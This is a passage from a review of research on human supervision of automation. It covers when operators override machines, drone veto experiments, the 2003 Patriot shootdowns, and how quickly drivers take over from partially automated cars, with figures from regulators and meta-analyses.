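By this calculation, scheduled returns make the most sense for automation that fails fairly often and for tasks that people do nearly as well as the machine. They are harder to justify for very reliable automation, although its operators probably get the least practice. The calculation leaves out loss of skill, which could change the result if an operator who is out of practice turns a recoverable failure into a disaster. An organisation in that position may do better to have operators practise in a simulator, or to schedule returns for quiet periods, when a slow or clumsy operator does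 little harm.

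## When do operators use the override, and when do they leave it alone?

An operator who notices something odd still has to decide whether to act. Suppose the robot arm turns towards container 6 when the operator expected container 4. The software may have made a mistake, or it may have found a better order. The operator often can't tell which in the few seconds available, and has to choose between trusting the software and trusting their own judgement.

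Operators seem to decide whether to override largely by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. Either can be far too high or too low, so operators leave some wrong actions alone and interrupt some right ones.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

Lee and Moray (1992) give the best-known account in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*. They studied people running a simulated milk pasteurization plant, who could work its controls by hand or leave them on automatic. In their model, people take manual control when their confidence in doing the job themselves exceeds their trust in the automatic controller, and otherwise leave the controller on.

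Trust here means, in the definition that most later researchers took from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, an attitude: the belief that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose by it. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to mark a scale. If people rate trust and self-confidence on the same scale, the rule is roughly

take over when self-confidence − trust > *b*

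where *b* is a personal leaning. Someone with a high *b* puts up with a machine that they consider somewhat worse than themselves, while someone with a negative *b* takes over even from one they consider slightly better. In a follow-up experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1994, a model combining trust, self-confidence and these individual leanings accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers.

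The comparison explains why operators who lose trust in a machine don't always override it. A trainee who thinks the robot arm's software is poor may still leave it alone because they expect to do worse. An expert with the same opinion of the software may interrupt it.

The fallback mode may also affect how readily people intervene. On the robot arm, an override switched the operator to decision support, so the operator needed confidence only in choosing a container. If the same key had required participants to steer with the SpaceBall, they would probably have pressed it less often. Kaber, Onal and Endsley's experiment had only one override route, so it can't confirm this.

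Besides trust and self-confidence, risk and mental workload can influence whether operators choose automatic or manual control. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) cites earlier work by Victor Riley in which these two factors could affect the choice more than trust did. An operator already dealing with two other problems may leave a doubtful plan running because there is no time to make a better one.

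### The pasteurizer

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray ran the experiments that most directly connect trust with intervention. *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) describes their simulated plant, in which raw milk flows from a vat, through a heater, to a valve. In Jieun Lee's later version, milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the start, and hotter milk is burnt and wasted. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty.

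The operator always controlled the heating by hand, but the pump had an automatic mode that matched its flow to that of the incoming milk. The operator could override this by switching to manual mode and typing in a target flow. Muir and Moray varied how accurately the pump produced the requested flow and how accurately the display reported the flow.

Each property could be accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by a changing amount, which makes nine different plants. In Lee's version, the constant error was 10 per cent, and the changing error was random with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the target. An operator can compensate for the constant error fairly easily by asking for a flow of about 45 to get 50. The changing error is smaller, but the operator can't learn to correct for it because it is random.

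People generally left the pump on automatic when they trusted it and worked it by hand when they didn't. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more. A trusting operator is therefore less likely to notice a mistake, as well as less likely to act on one. Excessive trust is also hard to correct, because an operator who monitors the machine less sees less evidence of its mistakes.

The operators' ratings of trust depended mostly on how competent they thought the pump was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of the pump also spread to its other functions, though not to separate equipment in the same plant. Some of this is reasonable, because a pump with a faulty display may well have other faults. But it means people can reject automation over a flaw that doesn't affect the plant's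 performance.

The correlation leaves some doubt about whether low trust led participants to choose manual control. They rated their trust after using the pump, so someone who chose manual control for another reason, such as boredom, might have reported low trust to match. This is less of a worry because Muir and Moray deliberately introduced the pump's faults before both the ratings and the switching.

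Muir and Moray also reported that trust rests at first on faith in how the machine will cope in future, then on its dependability, and finally on how predictable its behaviour is. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure and found that dependability, not faith, was the best predictor of overall trust. Their result undermines Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops, but it doesn't directly contradict the finding that people override what they distrust. Lee and Moray's experiments also support that finding, though they used much the same simulated plant.

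Trust can recover after a fault. In Lee and Moray's first experiment, trust fell when a fault appeared, then partly returned even though the fault continued, presumably because operators learned to work around it. Jieun Lee found that a period without errors restored trust. An operator's willingness to override may therefore depend heavily on how the machine performed in the last half-hour, which is a poor guide to the reliability of a machine that fails once a year.

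### Two ways to be wrong

An operator with an override key can make a mistake either by letting the machine carry out a wrong action or by interrupting a correct one.

| | The machine's action is right | The machine's action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator leaves it alone** | The work continues | Missing override |
| **The operator overrides it** | Needless override | A rescue, if the operator's own choice is better |

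Telling operators to step in more readily reduces missed overrides but increases needless ones, and telling them to hold back does the opposite. To reduce both, operators have to get better at distinguishing the machine's right actions from its wrong ones, through training, better displays or more time.

Operators are more likely to find out about the overrides they missed than the ones they didn't need to make. If a robot arm's operator leaves a bad plan alone and the arm hits something, everyone finds out. If the operator replaces a good plan with another that also works, nobody learns that the original would have been fine, because the arm never carried it out. An operator could make needless overrides for years and count each as a success. A simple remedy is to have the software finish the rejected plan in simulation afterwards and show the operator the result.

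### When an override pays

Whether an override is worth having depends on how often each mistake happens and how much it costs. Let

- *e* be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong,
- *d* the chance that the operator detects a wrong action and overrides it,
- *f* the chance that the operator's fix is correct,
- *n* the share of right actions that the operator needlessly overrides,
- *C* the cost of a wrong action that goes uncorrected, and
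- *k* the cost of a needless override.

If a failed fix costs the same as no fix, the average gain from each action the machine takes is

gain = *e* × *d* × *f* × *C* − (1 − *e*) × *n* × *k*

The following numbers are invented. The robot software makes 1,000 moves, of which 2 per cent are wrong. The operator catches half of the wrong moves and fixes 80 per cent of those. The operator also interrupts 5 per cent of the right moves. An uncorrected mistake counts as a loss of 100 units and a needless override as a loss of 5.

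The operator catches 10 of the 20 wrong moves and repairs 8, which saves 800 units. The operator also interrupts 49 of the 980 right moves, which loses 245 units. The override therefore produces a net gain of 555 units.

Now suppose a better version of the software makes only 2 wrong moves in 1,000, and the operator behaves as before. On average, the repairs save 80 units and the needless overrides lose about 250, for a net loss of about 170. The override does more good than harm only if the operator interrupts fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the right moves, compared with about 16 per cent for the old software. Operators therefore have to become much more selective as the machine improves.

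The size of the losses can matter more than the error rate, though. If an uncorrected mistake with the better software causes a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the repairs prevent 8,000 units of loss, and the override would be worth having even if the operator needlessly interrupted every correct move. This is the usual argument for keeping a person in charge of dangerous equipment, but it assumes that a needless override does little harm. That was probably true of the robot arm, since frequent interventions caused no clear delay. When a needless override can kill people, as with a missile defence battery, the calculation gives no general answer.

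The formula also treats the operator's behaviour as fixed. In practice, *d* and *n* both depend on trust. An operator who has just been proved right about one mistake may interrupt far more of the machine's correct actions for the next hour.

### Four aircraft and a 30-second veto

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested a veto in a simulated air strike. Each participant supervised four armed drones that had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets. Orders changed seven times in the quiet session and 13 times in the busy one. Some changes removed a target from the list, so the drone should no longer fire at it.

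The 12 participants, nine of whom were serving officers or officer cadets, worked at four levels of automation, with three people at each:

- **Manual:** the schedule appeared as a table of times, and the operator armed and fired every weapon.
- **Passive:** the same information appeared as a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline also highlighted busy periods ahead, and the computer recommended delaying particular targets to relieve them.
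- **Super active:** the computer armed and fired by itself. It gave up to 30 seconds' notice, during which the operator could veto the action.

The super active level, which is management by exception, had clear benefits. Mitchell and colleagues measured the time during which at least one drone was waiting for attention or doing something unhelpful, and this was shortest with the veto. In the busy session, operators with the veto scored significantly higher overall than those at the active level, but not significantly higher than those at the manual or passive levels. Observers also rated them better at understanding the current situation, perhaps because they had less to do and more time to look at the map. They were no better at predicting what would happen next.

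Operators with the veto didn't have more attention to spare, however. They took about as long as manual operators to answer routine questions from a commander. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping up with drones that fire by themselves takes mental effort, even when the operator has nothing to do by hand.

The most serious mistake was firing at a target that the orders had removed. Participants made eight such mistakes, seven of them in the busy session. The researchers' summary emphasises that management by exception produced more of these errors. However, manual control produced the most, and the differences between levels were not statistically significant. With three people at each level and nominally five chances per person, one or two lapses could change which level had the most errors.

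Operators at the super active level correctly cancelled 13 attacks, but used the veto box for only five. For the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues interpret this partly as a sign that the operators understood the problem well. They also suspect that the operators saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's, which they were reluctant to interfere with. If so, people may leave an override alone even when they know something is wrong, because of how the designer divided the work.

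The result shouldn't be used to choose between a veto and a request for consent, because none of the four levels required the computer to request consent before firing. An earlier drone experiment by Ruff and others, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss, found that management by consent worked better than manual control or management by exception.

### How often to change the machine's schedule

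In the drone experiment, operators who intervened too much performed worst. At the active level, operators who saw the highlighted busy periods were tempted to rearrange the whole schedule. They kept requesting delays for a single target until the last moment, long after approval had become unlikely, while the other drones waited. A delay that solved one clash often created another. The problems on the display were real, but many were far enough ahead that operators would have done better to wait.

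In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) then studied the pace of intervention directly. Operators supervised a network of different unmanned vehicles that could divide up tasks and plan routes among themselves. The software prompted operators at one of three rates to consider a new plan. Rapid replanning raised workload and made the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and often imposed their own changes added to their work and kept the vehicles from reaching their full capacity.

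Operators with more video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and perform better, while those with more negative attitudes to drones tended to perform worse. These are correlations between people, so they don't show that a few weeks of gaming would improve an operator's performance, but they fit the idea that an operator's prior attitude to the machine affects when they step in.

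One response is to let operators set the pace. In a follow-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, most operators changed how often the software prompted them, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of which one they started with. Knowing that people have preferences about pace is useful to a designer, but a comfortable pace isn't necessarily the best one.

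A new schedule is only worth making if something has changed since the last one. If no target has appeared and no vehicle has failed, replacing the machine's plan is usually needless, however carefully the operator does it. This is a reason to prompt operators in response to events rather than set a fixed number of interventions per hour.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army's Patriot batteries defend against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot launches only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, wrote that operators had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which they considered too short to identify false targets on the radar or to check with anyone else whether an aircraft was friendly. An operator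 could also abort a missile already in flight.

During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado after the system classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning of a hostile radar and fired at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three people.

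John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped investigate the shootdowns. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the second shootdown happened despite an attempt to strengthen human control. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so the batteries kept their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.

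On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director in charge of several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But only standby was keeping the system from firing, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false target, used its own seeker to search for a missile, and detected the F/A-18. As at Nagoya, people gave a command whose effect depended on a mode that they had forgotten or did not know about.

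An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what their training taught them. The Army had told crews to trust the system without question. After the 1991 Gulf War, it had also assigned less experienced people to the job and reduced their training, which concentrated on set drills. A 2003 Army briefing quoted by Cummings and colleagues described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the weapon.

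Lee and Moray's account predicts that these crews would rarely override the machine, because the Army had raised their trust in it and given them little reason for confidence in their own judgement. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Official policy required "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience this often meant little more than having somebody at the console.

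Hawley wants crews to practise on hard, unscripted cases so that they learn when to trust the system and when to check it. But he no longer claims to know how much training is enough, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught operators to question its classifications. It did not make training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in later tests when events departed from the script.

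A needless veto can be just as dangerous. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, credit the automatic mode with successful defence against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars and argue that modern threats approach too fast for people to manage without it. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval, so this largely took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the decision did no harm, but the rule could have kept a battery from stopping one.

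Training can't fix every problem in such a system. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to confuse with targets. Hawley mainly criticizes the design for giving operators very few points at which they could influence an engagement short of switching the mode off. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on AI in weapons, argues more broadly that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It proposes that the military certify these design choices before awarding a contract.

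### Helping people trust the machine the right amount

Telling operators that a machine is 90 per cent reliable doesn't help them decide whether a particular action is among the 10 per cent it gets wrong. It can even do harm. In a driving study that Jieun Lee describes, people who received an introduction that encouraged trust in an automated car relied on it more and paid less attention.

An alternative is to show operators how confident the machine is in each case. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with a computer aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response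 when it wasn't working. This is good evidence that a confidence display can make operators less likely to miss a needed correction without simply making them distrust the machine.

Showing operators the machine's reasons has had more mixed results. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which people took longer to plan drone routes when the computer did more of the work, because they spent time checking its imperfect suggestions. They conclude that a display should communicate the computer's rationale efficiently. That would help if it made checking faster, but people may also accept the explanation without checking the suggestion.

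In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies, both of which gave them something to check.

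In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In both studies, people judged written answers at their own pace, so neither shows that the same measures would work for someone with 15 seconds to stop an action.

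A system can also direct the operator's attention to where an override is most likely to be useful. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) used a model to calculate which of several search-and-rescue robots an operator should attend to next. They concluded that such a system should guide operators rather than dictate to them, because small changes in the situation could make the model's predictions wrong. The operator still has to decide when to overrule the advice.

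All these measures depend on how well the software estimates its own uncertainty. On 2 April 2003, the false missile came from the radar data. If Patriot had calculated a confidence figure from the same data, that figure might have been high, giving the tactical director another reason not to intervene. To catch such errors, the operator needs evidence from a separate source, such as a second radar, and enough time to look at it.

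## How quickly and how well do people regain control?

An operator who is right to override the machine can still be too late, because the machine continues as planned while the operator notices the problem and works out what to do. Most measurements of this delay come from cars. In experiments, drivers typically touch the brake or turn the wheel within about three seconds of a warning. But they can take more than half a minute to steer steadily, and some look straight at an obstacle and still hit it.

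### The time budget

To take over successfully, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, switch out of the automatic mode and act. These steps can overlap, but if they happen one after another, then

time to notice + time to understand + time to switch + time to act < time left before harm

The right-hand side is the time budget. On the telerobot, an error message alerted the operator to a breakdown, and switching to manual control took one key press. In a car, the driver may have to put down a phone and move both hands to the wheel.

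Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, when a broken-down vehicle comes into view 150 metres ahead. The automation doesn't react. If the driver brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs this distance to stop:

31.3² / (2 × 7) = 70 metres

That leaves 80 metres, which the car covers in about 2.6 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice the vehicle, realise that the automation won't brake, and get a foot onto the brake pedal. A driver who takes 3 seconds hits the vehicle at about 31 mph, and one who takes 4 seconds hits it at about 56 mph. Steering round it might take less distance than stopping, but the driver would need to check the next lane first.

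### Cars that ask and cars that don't

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and step in without being asked. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, and the car requests a takeover when it needs one. Level 2 is supervisory control with override, while a Level 3 takeover is more like the telerobot's breakdowns, which the machine signalled.

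The designer of a Level 3 system can set the time budget for a takeover in advance, at least for foreseeable events. In a simulator experiment described in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, drivers had 45 seconds to take over at the end of an automated stretch of road, but 8 seconds after an unexpected event such as a sensor failure. At Level 2, the time budget depends on when the hazard becomes visible, and the car may never detect it.

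The levels of driving automation describe what drivers should be doing, whereas Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, classify driving by what the driver and the automation are actually doing. In their scheme, someone watching a film in a Level 2 car is in the same state as someone watching one in a Level 3 car, but the Level 2 driver may get no request to take over.

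### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first intervention. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no need to hurry.

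The table shows the average difference when a single study compared two conditions.

| Condition | Increase in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Request is only visual, not a sound | 1.41 seconds |
| Long time budget, not a short one | 1.35 seconds |
| Driver is using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds |
| First takeover, not the second | 1.00 second |
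| No takeover request | 0.58 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds |
| Driver is doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 seconds |

The figures for visual requests, closed eyes and traffic come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, also links alerts with faster takeovers. It links heavier traffic with faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Traffic may make drivers more watchful beforehand but give them more to check once they have to act.

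Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, often sensibly, to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. Practice matters more for interpreting the average takeover time. Most of the studies tested each person several times, so many of the measured takeovers came from people who had just done another. A driver whose car has worked well for a year is more like a participant on the first trial, and is probably slower than the average.

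The average also does not show the drivers most likely to crash. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much group averages varied, not how much individual drivers did. Some studies left out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average times also had more variation among their drivers, but they warn against using their results to choose a safe time budget.

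### A fast reaction can still be a bad takeover

Many experimenters count a takeover as complete when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down. A startled driver can do either without knowing what is happening. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers who had little time to take over reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

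*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study of 32 people using a Level 2 system that reached its limit in a bend. Drivers took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, which is quick compared with the times in the meta-analysis, but all 32 still moved into the oncoming lane. The bend may have required a faster response than people can give, and if so, the driver was not a realistic fallback in that situation.

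In the study's second scenario, the car's emergency braking system braked for no reason. Drivers could override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 did not, even though half the participants had received the kind of information found in a car manual. Pressing the accelerator during an emergency stop is not obvious, and people may not think in time of an override they have only read about.

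Automatic steering may also disrupt steering skill. Drivers normally steer towards where they are looking, and this link lapses when the car steers. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an earlier experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those who took over from automatic steering swung further sideways and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along.

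### Handovers every six minutes, or after looking away

A timed shift might help if drivers steer better when they know a handover is coming. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested this in a motorway simulator with automation set to 70 mph, and analysed the results of 37 drivers. Everyone tried two arrangements:

- **Fixed:** the automation switched off after every six minutes.
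- **Variable:** the automation switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least ten seconds.

In both, the driver then had manual control for one minute. Merat and colleagues compared the first handover of each kind.

Under both arrangements, drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. Drivers were still adjusting their steering during that time, which doesn't mean they were helpless. Merat and colleagues did not compare their steering with that of people who had been driving manually throughout.

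Drivers kept their eyes on the road more steadily and made more small steering corrections after fixed handovers than after variable ones, which Merat and colleagues interpret as better control. The car's position in the lane varied by an average of 0.27 metres after fixed handovers and 0.51 metres after variable ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The figure for variable handovers differed greatly between drivers, so a few bad takeovers may have produced most of the gap.

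The experiment also can't separate the benefit of a predictable handover from the harm of inattention, because in the variable drive, looking away from the road triggered the handover. A third drive, with handovers at random times while people were watching the road, would have shown how much predictability matters by itself.

Merat and colleagues considered regular switch-offs impractical for ordinary driving. Their variable rule was useful, though, because by the third switch-off about half the drivers had learned to keep the automation on by watching the road.

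### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Drivers supervising automation can crash even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers in the relevant comparison, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

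*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-examined these 76 drives. The experimenters had told all the drivers about the system's limits, including that it might not handle objects in the lane. The car travelled at up to 70 km/h towards an object in its lane. The object was visible from about 11 seconds away, but then the vehicle in front hid it until about 3 seconds before the car would reach it.

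Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of 30 drivers crashed with the rule, and 12 of 46 crashed without it. Drivers in both groups began steering at about the same time. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel in response, and about half never steered.

Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. The high-trust drivers showed surprise about 7.6 seconds before reaching the object, almost the same as the low-trust drivers, but they typically started steering only 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. They had seen the object early enough and were apparently waiting for the car to deal with it. Nearly all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

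People gave these ratings after the event, so a crash may have influenced what they remembered. The stationary "car" was an inflatable dummy, and participants may have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let them hit anything dangerous. People hit the dummy car about as often as the garbage bag (8 of 30 and 13 of 46), so a reasonable decision to run over a harmless bag doesn't explain the crashes.

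Most of the delay was the time drivers took to understand the situation. A camera can measure where a driver is looking, and a sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, but neither can detect whether the driver believes the car is about to brake.

### Helping interrupted supervisors catch up

People supervising ships or air traffic usually have more time to respond than drivers on a motorway, so a supervisor who has been busy elsewhere may be able to work out what is happening before acting. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested a simple aid for this in a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses a vessel's thrusters to hold it in place, for example beside an oil platform.

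Twenty-two novices monitored nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In half the scenarios, they spent about two minutes on another task before the alarm. The aid put an arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen significantly, but participants had to judge for themselves whether the change mattered.

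After an interruption, people chose correctly 58 per cent of the time without the arrow aid and 78 per cent with it, close to the 80 per cent achieved by people who watched without interruption or aid. They also reported lower workload with the aid. The aid did not help people who had not been interrupted, so it may be best to show the arrows only to someone who has just returned.

The aid improved speed much less. Interrupted people took 26.4 seconds to respond correctly without it and 23.9 seconds with it, while uninterrupted people took 14.6 seconds. Even this small improvement is uncertain, because van der Kleij and colleagues used a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give a *p* value of about 0.09. The arrows showed what had changed but not what the person had been thinking about before the interruption, so people still had to recall that. The task ended when people chose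 a response, without their having to steer the vessel, so the experiment tested only the noticing and understanding parts of a takeover.

In *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, Kim tried to keep supervisors informed before they were needed. Eight people from a Dutch aerospace faculty, none of them professional controllers, watched software direct simulated air traffic. About every 100 seconds, they answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic. The easier questions covered current facts and their meaning, such as whether an aircraft was of a heavy type. The harder questions also required predictions, such as how soon a conflict would become critical. In some runs, the automation failed after seven minutes, and the participants directed the traffic by hand for the remaining four.

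One minute after the failure, people who had been answering the harder questions reported lower workload. But they did not keep aircraft significantly further apart, trigger fewer conflict warnings or direct traffic more efficiently. Workload was compared at several different times, so the difference could be due to chance. Every participant received questions of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether asking questions is better than leaving supervisors alone. Some participants guessed the answers to the harder questions. Participants said the questions helped most when they pointed to aircraft that later came into conflict.

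A supervisor who isn't ready to take over could get help or different duties before anything fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, studied workload, fatigue and trust as possible early signs of this in simulated air traffic control. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) applies the time budget to automated merchant ships, aiming to develop guidelines for taking control.

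### What has happened on real roads

Carmakers' early methods for checking that drivers were paying attention were poorly suited to the short time drivers may have to take over. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, compared the Level 2 systems of seven carmakers from around 2017. Most judged whether the driver was engaged by steering or a touch of the wheel, and only General Motors used a camera that watched the driver. Tesla's system first beeped 15 seconds after the first visual warning and turned off automatic steering after 30 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph would travel almost a kilometre.

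In 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its backup driver was watching television on a phone. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that investigations of Level 2 crashes identified overreliance on the automation, misunderstanding of its limits, and confusion about which mode it was in as contributing factors.

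The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most of the drivers had enough time to act but braked or steered late or not at all. The agency judged that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for such a permissive system. Tesla had already changed the software in a recall of about two million cars, and the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the changes were adequate.

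Monitoring drivers with cameras hasn't solved the problem. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera checks where they are looking. In January 2025, the regulator expanded an investigation that followed two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles. It noted that the system was designed, to avoid braking for false alarms, not to respond to stationary objects detected far ahead at 62 mph or more. The driver therefore has much the same task as on Victor and colleagues' test track, but at a higher speed and in the dark.

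In October 2025, the regulator opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the company's more capable supervised system had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. One question was whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. Red lights are hard to supervise because a driver may not be able to tell that the car won't stop until it is almost too late to brake.

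European regulators have concentrated on where drivers look. From July 2026, European Union rules require every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Above 50 km/h, it must respond once the driver has looked down and away from the road for about 3.5 seconds. That should detect many people who are reading a phone, but it won't detect someone who is watching an obstacle and expecting the car to stop.

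Field reports also include successful interventions. In late 2025, the American Automobile Association reported on tests of several driver assistance systems in heavy Los Angeles traffic. The test drivers encountered a notable problem about every nine minutes on average and usually had to intervene. They knew they were testing the systems, but problems this frequent would prompt other drivers to watch the road too.

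*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* contains accounts from people who used Tesla's supervised system on public roads. One driver, who had learned how the system tended to fail, saw a woman waiting at a crossing, correctly predicted that the car would turn towards her, and was ready before it did. Another avoided an object only because a passenger happened to point it out. Such accounts can't show how common either kind of takeover is, partly because people who failed to take over may be less likely to give interviews.

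### Could supervised cars still be safer?

Defenders of supervised automation can accept these results and still argue that it may prevent more crashes than inattentive supervisors cause, because people driving without it also get distracted, fall asleep and react late. Experiments that stage a failure can't test this because they leave out the miles on which the automation kept a drowsy driver in the lane.

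Tesla's crash figures probably make Autopilot look safer than it is, because people use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported about one crash for every 6.4 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with about one per million miles in Teslas driven without it. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age, Autopilot's apparent advantage largely disappeared. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, but much stronger evidence for automatic emergency braking, which works while a person drives. Cars with partial automation should therefore be compared with manually driven cars that have emergency braking.

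Better evidence would need the number of miles driven with the system on and off, for the same models on the same kinds of road, in similar weather and with similar drivers. US rules require companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, but not the miles driven without a crash. The 30-second window might miss some crashes that follow bad takeovers, since drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed up to 40 seconds to regain stable control.

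A carmaker could avoid most of these problems with a randomised trial. It could switch the system on for a randomly chosen half of new buyers and compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the system was in use at the time. If cars without the system crash once per million miles, and having it available cuts crashes by a fifth, the trial would need about 350 million miles in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 30,000 cars driven for a year, and large carmakers sell far more than that. Detecting the same reduction in deaths would take more than two million cars in each group, because the United States has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

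## Do the laboratory findings hold for trained operators in real plants?

Much of the evidence on monitoring and recovery comes from students who learned a simulated task in a few hours. Human factors researchers have drawn from it the general rule that when a machine does more of a task, routine results improve and workload falls, but people cope worse when the machine fails. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens named this the lumberjack effect because, with trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

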